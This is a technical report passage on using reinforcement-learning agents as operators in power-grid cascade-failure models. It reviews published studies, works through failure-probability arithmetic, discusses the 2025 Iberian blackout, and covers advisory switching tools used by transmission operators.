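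The Paris opponent never attacks two lines in the same area at once, while a storm is most likely to bring down neighbouring lines. Neighbouring outages are often worse for the grid, because each line may be the main alternative route for the other's power. They can also cut off a substation completely, and then switching cannot help the customers there.

A more realistic opponent would generate a storm's path, then disconnect some of the lines along it. To see how the agent handles unfamiliar combinations of outages, researchers could train it on storms in some parts of the grid and test it on storms in others. They would also need to work out how much load the best possible response could have saved in each storm, since some customers would lose power whatever the agent did.

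## Learned operators in cascade simulations

Competitions measure how long an agent can keep a grid running, while blackout researchers estimate how likely an outage is to spread and how many customers would lose power if it did. They usually do this with a cascade model, a program that simulates chains of failures from thousands of starting points. Every cascade model includes assumptions about the operator, and a few research groups now use a learned agent in that role.

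### How a cascade model runs

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, describe a typical model. (This is not the Baidu team, whose first author is also called Zhou.) It works as a loop:

1. The program picks a moment from a week of demand and generation data and takes the lines in the starting outage out of service.
2. If the grid has split into islands, generators in each island raise or lower their output to match demand. Where they cannot produce enough, the program cuts off some of the demand.
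3. The program solves the power flow. If there is no solution, it records a system failure and stops.
4. The operator, if the model has one, takes an action, and the program solves the power flow again.
5. Each overloaded line may trip. If any do, the program goes back to step 2. If none do, the cascade is over.

A line with loading ρ trips with probability 2(ρ − 1) when ρ is between 1 and 1.5, and always trips when ρ is above 1.5.

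If one of the three identical lines from the start of this report fails, the other two rise from 70% to 105% of their limits, and each has a 10% chance of tripping. Both hold 0.9² = 81% of the time. If only one trips, the last line rises to 210% and trips in the next round. The city therefore loses its supply 19% of the time. In Grid2Op it would do so every time unless the agent acted, because no line can stay overloaded for more than two steps. An agent's failure rate in one model therefore can't simply be applied to the other, even on the same grid.

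Each pass through the loop is one round of outages. Zhou, He and colleagues cite records of real cascades in which the rounds are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, so an operator often has time to act.

### Perfect operators and absent ones

Many older cascade models assume a perfect operator. In OPA, a widely used model from the early 2000s, an optimiser redispatches the generators in every round. It finds the cheapest way to keep all lines within their limits and sheds load only where necessary. Lines loaded to their limits may then fail at random.

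Zhu and Liu (2019), in *Mitigating Multi-Stage Cascading Failure by Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to imitate an operator. Their optimiser minimises

Σ cᵢgᵢ + Σ dⱼsⱼ,

where gᵢ is the output of generator i, cᵢ its cost, sⱼ the load shed at location j and dⱼ the cost of shedding it. Supply has to match demand, and generators and lines have to stay within their limits.

An operator of this kind has exact data on the state of the grid, acts without delay, and performs as well with ten lines out as with one. But it optimizes only for the present moment. For example, if a cheap power station sends its output down a line with a 100 MW limit, the cheapest plan may load the line to exactly 100 MW, because the formula assigns no value to spare capacity. The next outage could then overload the line.

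Zhu and Liu trained an agent to correct this by choosing the line limit that the optimiser had to respect, between 80% and 125% of a standard value. A low limit keeps some capacity in reserve but may leave the optimiser without a solution. In training, a 118-substation grid faced up to three successive disturbances and survived 298 of 400 runs with a small neural network and 309 with a larger one. Zhu and Liu report no runs with the limit fixed at the standard value, so it is unclear how many collapses the agents prevented.

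Zhou, He and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their comparison runs, where the program balances supply and demand but nobody relieves overloaded lines. Real operators and learned agents both fall somewhere between these extremes, though the agents may fail in different situations than people do.

### Three agents in the loop

Like the influence-graph study by Zhou, He and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) and *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues, 2024) train agents to stop cascades. The three agents act at different points.

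| Study | What the agent does, and when | Starting outages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, He and colleagues | Opens at most one line per round, before overloaded lines trip | One or two lines on 14 substations, two to four on 118 | Fewer rounds and line outages, slightly less load shed |
| Meng and colleagues | Sets the output of every generator once per stage | A new disturbance at each of up to three stages | Grid survived 95.5% of runs on 14 substations and 97.8% on 118 |
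| Dwivedi and colleagues | Switches one line when the highest loading reaches 95% on 36 substations, or 100% on 118 | None described | Survival 41% longer than doing nothing on 36 substations, 32% longer on 118 |

#### Opening a line to stop a cascade

An influence graph records which line outages tend to follow which others. Zhou, He and colleagues extended the idea by giving their agent the loading of every line and a full record of which lines were out. The agent could disconnect one more line or do nothing. Disconnecting another line after an outage can help by shifting power onto paths with more spare capacity.

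The starting outages included groups of lines that meet at one substation, because such groups fail together unusually often in real outage records. These outages resemble storm damage more closely than those caused by the opponents in the competitions.

In 1,000 test cascades on the 118-substation grid, the agent clearly reduced the number of rounds and line outages. Zhou, He and colleagues plot these reductions but don't give percentages. The amount of load shed fell only slightly.

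This is because the reward subtracted about one point for each extra line outage and each extra round, but only half a point for losing half of the remaining demand. It therefore favoured saving one line over keeping half of the remaining demand connected. This is the wrong objective for a modeller who wants to know the size of blackouts, because a reduction in line outages is a poor substitute for a reduction in lost demand.

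The agent usually did nothing, and when it acted, it opened some lines much more often than others. Zhou, He and colleagues suggest that operators could concentrate on those critical lines. A short list of fixed rules might then replace many of the agent's decisions, but the team did not test such a list.

#### Setting generation between disturbances

In the study by Meng and colleagues, each stage begins with a disturbance such as the loss of a line in an earthquake. The cascade runs until the grid settles or collapses. If the grid survives, an aftershock may start another stage. The agent sets each generator's output as a share of its capacity and cannot intervene between individual line trips.

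Meng and colleagues trained an agent on each grid for 300 runs, tested it on 1,000 more, and compared it with three simple rules:

| Generator output | Runs survived, 14 substations | Runs survived, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Random | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Maximum | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Half of maximum | 85.6% | 97.0% |

Compared with the best fixed rule, the agent reduced failures from 6.7% to 4.5% on the smaller grid and from 3.0% to 2.2% on the larger one. If each rule was also tested in 1,000 runs, chance could easily explain the difference on the larger grid. Meng and colleagues say most of the agent's actions were similar, so it may have learned little more than a good fixed setting for each grid.

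The experiments did not include a baseline that leaves the generators at their normal output, which is the comparison a modeller would want most. The reward for surviving rises with the share of the original demand still connected, so some runs in which the grid survived presumably still left customers without power.

#### Acting before the first trip

Dwivedi and colleagues used Grid2Op. Their agent acts earlier than the other two, when a line is close to its limit or has just reached it. Much of its work is to prevent cascades from starting.

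An agent that switches lines at random during training causes many blackouts, so it sees little of the grid's normal operation. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore used a quick estimate to choose which lines to try. If line k opens, the new flow in line ℓ is approximately

F′ℓ = Fℓ + Dℓₖ · Fₖ,

where Dℓₖ is the share of line k's power that moves to line ℓ. During training the agent favoured switches that should bring the worst line within its limit without overloading another. In operation, its network shortlisted five actions and the estimate chose among them.

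Over 32 four-week test scenarios on the 36-substation grid, this agent survived 6,657 of 8,062 steps on average. An agent that explored at random survived 5,929, and one that took no action survived 4,734. By the figures in the study's table, this agent therefore lasted 41% longer than the one that took no action. The study's text gives the improvement over its baselines as 25.2%, but that is the gain of the randomly exploring agent.

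On the 118-substation grid, the agent lasted 5,767 steps, compared with 4,372 for taking no action and 2,814 for a program that only reconnected lines. Modellers should therefore not assume that reconnecting a line always makes the grid safer, even though most competition agents use some form of this reconnection rule.

### None of the three tested unseen outages

Zhou, He and colleagues varied both demand and starting outages in their test, but they do not describe keeping any outages out of training. Some combinations of demand and outages may have been new by chance, but they do not report results for those separately. Meng and colleagues do not describe separate training and test disturbances. Dwivedi and colleagues kept demand scenarios out of training, but not line outages.

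A modeller therefore can't learn from these studies how much worse an agent performs in an unfamiliar cascade. The best direct measurement is still de Jong and colleagues' experiment, in which a neural network without simulation support failed on about 1.6 times as many days as one trained on the test outages. The experiment covered outages of two lines on a small grid, and neither outage was the third or fourth step of a cascade.

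### Why one failure rate is not enough

The simplest way to add a learned operator to a cascade model is to give it the same chance of failing at every stage. This could badly underestimate the probability of large blackouts. As an invented example, suppose a blackout happens only if the operator fails at three stages in a row. With a 5% chance of failure at each stage, the probability of a blackout is 0.05³ = 0.0125%. If the chance instead rises from 5% to 40% to 80%, the probability is 1.6%, or 128 times as high. There are good reasons to expect the chance of failure to rise.

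With more lines out, the grid has less spare capacity and fewer actions can help. The situation is also likely to be less similar to anything in the agent's training, since the number of possible combinations of outages grows so quickly. And the cascades that reach a second stage are a biased sample, because the agent has already failed to stop each of them once.

It helps to separate the outages that no operator could survive from the agent's own mistakes. Let u be the probability that no available action can save the grid at a given stage, and q the agent's chance of failing when one could. The total chance of failure is

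f = u + (1 − u)q.

The invented figures above could come from these values:

| Stage | No action can work (u) | Agent fails when one could (q) | Total chance of failure (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 80% |

A perfect agent would reduce q to zero but leave u unchanged. The chance of failing all three stages would then be 0.1% (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5) instead of 1.6%. A modeller who attributed every failure to the agent would expect better training to prevent all of these blackouts, including those that only new lines, more generation or load shedding could prevent.

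Cubing even an accurately measured average failure rate would underestimate the probability of a blackout, because most of the stages in the average are easy first ones. Out of 1,000 cascades, 50 would reach the second stage, 20 would reach the third, and 16 would end in a blackout. That makes 86 failures in 1,070 stages, or 8%. Cubing 8% gives a blackout probability of 0.05%, about a thirtieth of the true 1.6%.

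The value of q should therefore depend at least on how many lines are out and how far the grid's state is from those seen in training. That distance is harder to define than the number of outages, but a modeller could start by checking whether the training data included the same lines out together, and loadings as high. Researchers would need to test the agent separately at each number of outages, with some combinations held back from training. Rajaei and colleagues' networks lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar outages on large grids than on a small one, so values of q measured on a 14-substation grid may be too pessimistic for a national grid.

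### Running the whole agent in the model

A modeller can avoid some of this guesswork by running the agent itself inside the cascade model, but the result will be useful only if the simulation includes everything around the neural network.

An agent that acts only when a line reaches 95% loading should get no credit for preparing the grid on a day when every line stays below that level. Its simulation check must also follow the cascade model's rules. If overloaded lines trip at random in that model, the check can predict the loading after an action but not which lines will trip next.

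Cascade models often start from a snapshot of the grid in its standard layout. But a learned agent may have changed several substations before the outage, as in the largest group of failures that Lehna and colleagues found. An outage that is harmless in the standard layout may be dangerous in the new one, or the reverse. Modellers should therefore run the agent through the hours or days before the outage and start the cascade from the resulting grid state.

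Some outages cause failures that no agent with the same available actions could prevent, and the loss of line 93 was apparently one of them. A failure belongs in u only if an exhaustive search finds no sequence of actions that saves the grid. If a limited search finds none, the cause of the failure remains uncertain.

The number of actions an agent can take during a cascade depends on how quickly lines trip. If rounds are 10 to 20 minutes apart, a Grid2Op agent would have two to four decisions between them, while Zhou, He and colleagues allowed one. If a line trips instantly, the agent has no time to act. Giving an agent one action after every trip, however fast the trips come, would overstate the agent's performance.

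### A competition score is not a failure probability

Under the 2020 rules, a score of 60 can correspond to a failure rate of 25% or of 50%, because different numbers of completed weeks can produce the same average, so it does not imply a 40% chance of failure. The 2021 score is even less suitable for estimating failure rates, because it also counts alarms.

Completed weeks are a better starting point. Baidu's agent completed 16 of 24 weeks on one of the 2020 test sets, with one attack a day. If attacks caused all the failures and each was equally dangerous, its chance q of failing after an attack satisfies

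(1 − q)⁷ = 16/24,

which gives a q of about 5.6%. With only 24 weeks, anything from roughly 2% to 10% would fit the result.

This figure is an average over ten known lines that fail one at a time and return to service after four hours. It could serve as a rough value for the first stage of a cascade on that grid, but it does not cover the second stage, and it still includes any attacks that no agent could have survived. The weekly failure rate would be worse because it also depends on how often the opponent attacks.

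### What Grid2Op leaves out

All these failure rates are for overloads, which are only one way a grid can collapse. Grid2Op focuses on decisions a human could make about once a minute. According to its documentation, it does not aim to simulate very fast automatic controls, although a user can connect it to a power-flow program that does. Protection against abnormal voltage is planned but not yet included.

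Much of the physics depends on the power-flow program. According to its *Disclaimer*, lightsim2grid, a fast solver written mainly for Grid2Op, calculates only steady states and puts no limit on how much reactive power a generator can supply or absorb.

Reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. It largely determines voltage. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a power line does both, producing a roughly constant amount but absorbing an amount that grows with the square of its current.

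Suppose a power line always produces 60 units of reactive power and absorbs 90 at full current, so it absorbs a net 30. Absorption varies with the square of the current, so at half the current the line absorbs only 22.5 units. It then produces a net 37.5, which pushes the voltage up. A lightly loaded grid can therefore have dangerously high voltage while looking safe to an agent that watches for overloads.

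### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in the first blackout of its kind in Europe. The official inquiry, by a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, found that the blackout had many interacting causes.

Half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage began to oscillate. According to Bialek, operators responded by reconnecting ten 400 kV lines and reducing exports to France. They also switched off some reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the measures against the oscillations worked but that voltages rose, though they stayed within the permitted range.

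Voltage then climbed quickly. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Spain loses 355 MW of generation in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW goes in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW goes across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

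Each generator that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and made more trips likely. The fall in generation then lowered the frequency, and automatic systems shed load to restore the balance, which is the usual last resort against a blackout. In this case, shedding load contributed to the blackout by raising the voltage again. Bialek explains that the voltage rose because the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power and the lines were now carrying less current.

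Training an agent to keep line loading low would not have discouraged it from taking any of the measures that reduced the flows. Reconnecting lines and cutting exports both lowered the average loading, so a reward based on loading would probably have risen as the blackout approached. Agents that automatically reconnect every available line would have been even more likely to do what the operators did.

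Standard Grid2Op also could not have reproduced the cascade. By default, a run ends when the first generator disconnects, so it cannot simulate a chain of generator trips. ENTSO-E found that conventional power stations in Spain did too little to control voltage and that renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage. With a solver that ignores reactive power limits, simulated generators could have held the voltage down by absorbing more reactive power than real ones could.

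Only 24 seconds passed between the first major trip and the separation from France and Morocco. That is less than a tenth of a Grid2Op step, so no agent that decides every five minutes could have intervened. Such an agent might have helped earlier if it had monitored voltages and been able to switch shunt reactors. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest by hand quickly enough.

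Bialek contrasts this blackout with the North American and Italian blackouts of 2003 and the European disturbance of 2006, in which one line after another tripped. Grid2Op's overload rule is a reasonable model of the slower parts of those events. A modeller can use an agent's results for those parts, but needs a separate model for voltage, frequency and fast protection. Adding a fixed safety margin to the agent's failure rate would not be enough, because an action that relieves an overload may make a voltage problem worse.

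### Advisers in the control room

A modeller also has to decide whether the agent takes switching actions itself or only recommends them to people. In the public accounts from the grid operators discussed below, switching tools still only make recommendations.

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions to propose substation layouts for the next day in a part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). The human operator compares the proposals and makes the final choice.

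GridOptions uses search rather than reinforcement learning. It calculates the flows for all permitted layouts, including the flows after single outages, then searches for schedules that keep loading low without too much switching. Simple schedules often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. But the full search took a long time, and operators had to study each unfamiliar schedule before they could trust it. TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist in the first deployment, which it could update about once a month.

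Other operators have similar tools. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, reported in December 2025 that software for choosing grid layouts was partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. It still considered the technology early-stage, with trials and deployments that support control rooms. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project that uses reinforcement learning to choose layouts, but that project also aims to build a system that makes recommendations.

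Swissgrid (2026) describes an AI tool that decides how much balancing energy Switzerland needs and activates it without waiting for approval. Balancing energy is an increase or decrease in generation that corrects the difference between supply and demand. The tool went into operation between January and May 2025, and operators regularly check its results. It doesn't switch lines, and Swissgrid does not say whether the tool uses reinforcement learning.

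None of these accounts describes a learned agent that switches a live transmission grid on its own, though one may exist. In their paper on the 2021 competition, Marot and colleagues expected human operators to remain in charge of such actions for the foreseeable future.

A cascade model of today's grids should therefore represent the operator as a person who receives software advice, takes time to read it, and may reject it. That person will catch some of the software's mistakes, but a modeller shouldn't assume that the person and the software fail independently. Suppose the advice is wrong 40% of the time in some grid state. If the operator misses 10% of errors, as on an ordinary day, the chance of a wrong action is 4%. In the third stage of an unfamiliar cascade, with alarms sounding and little time, the operator may miss half of the errors, which raises the chance to 20%.
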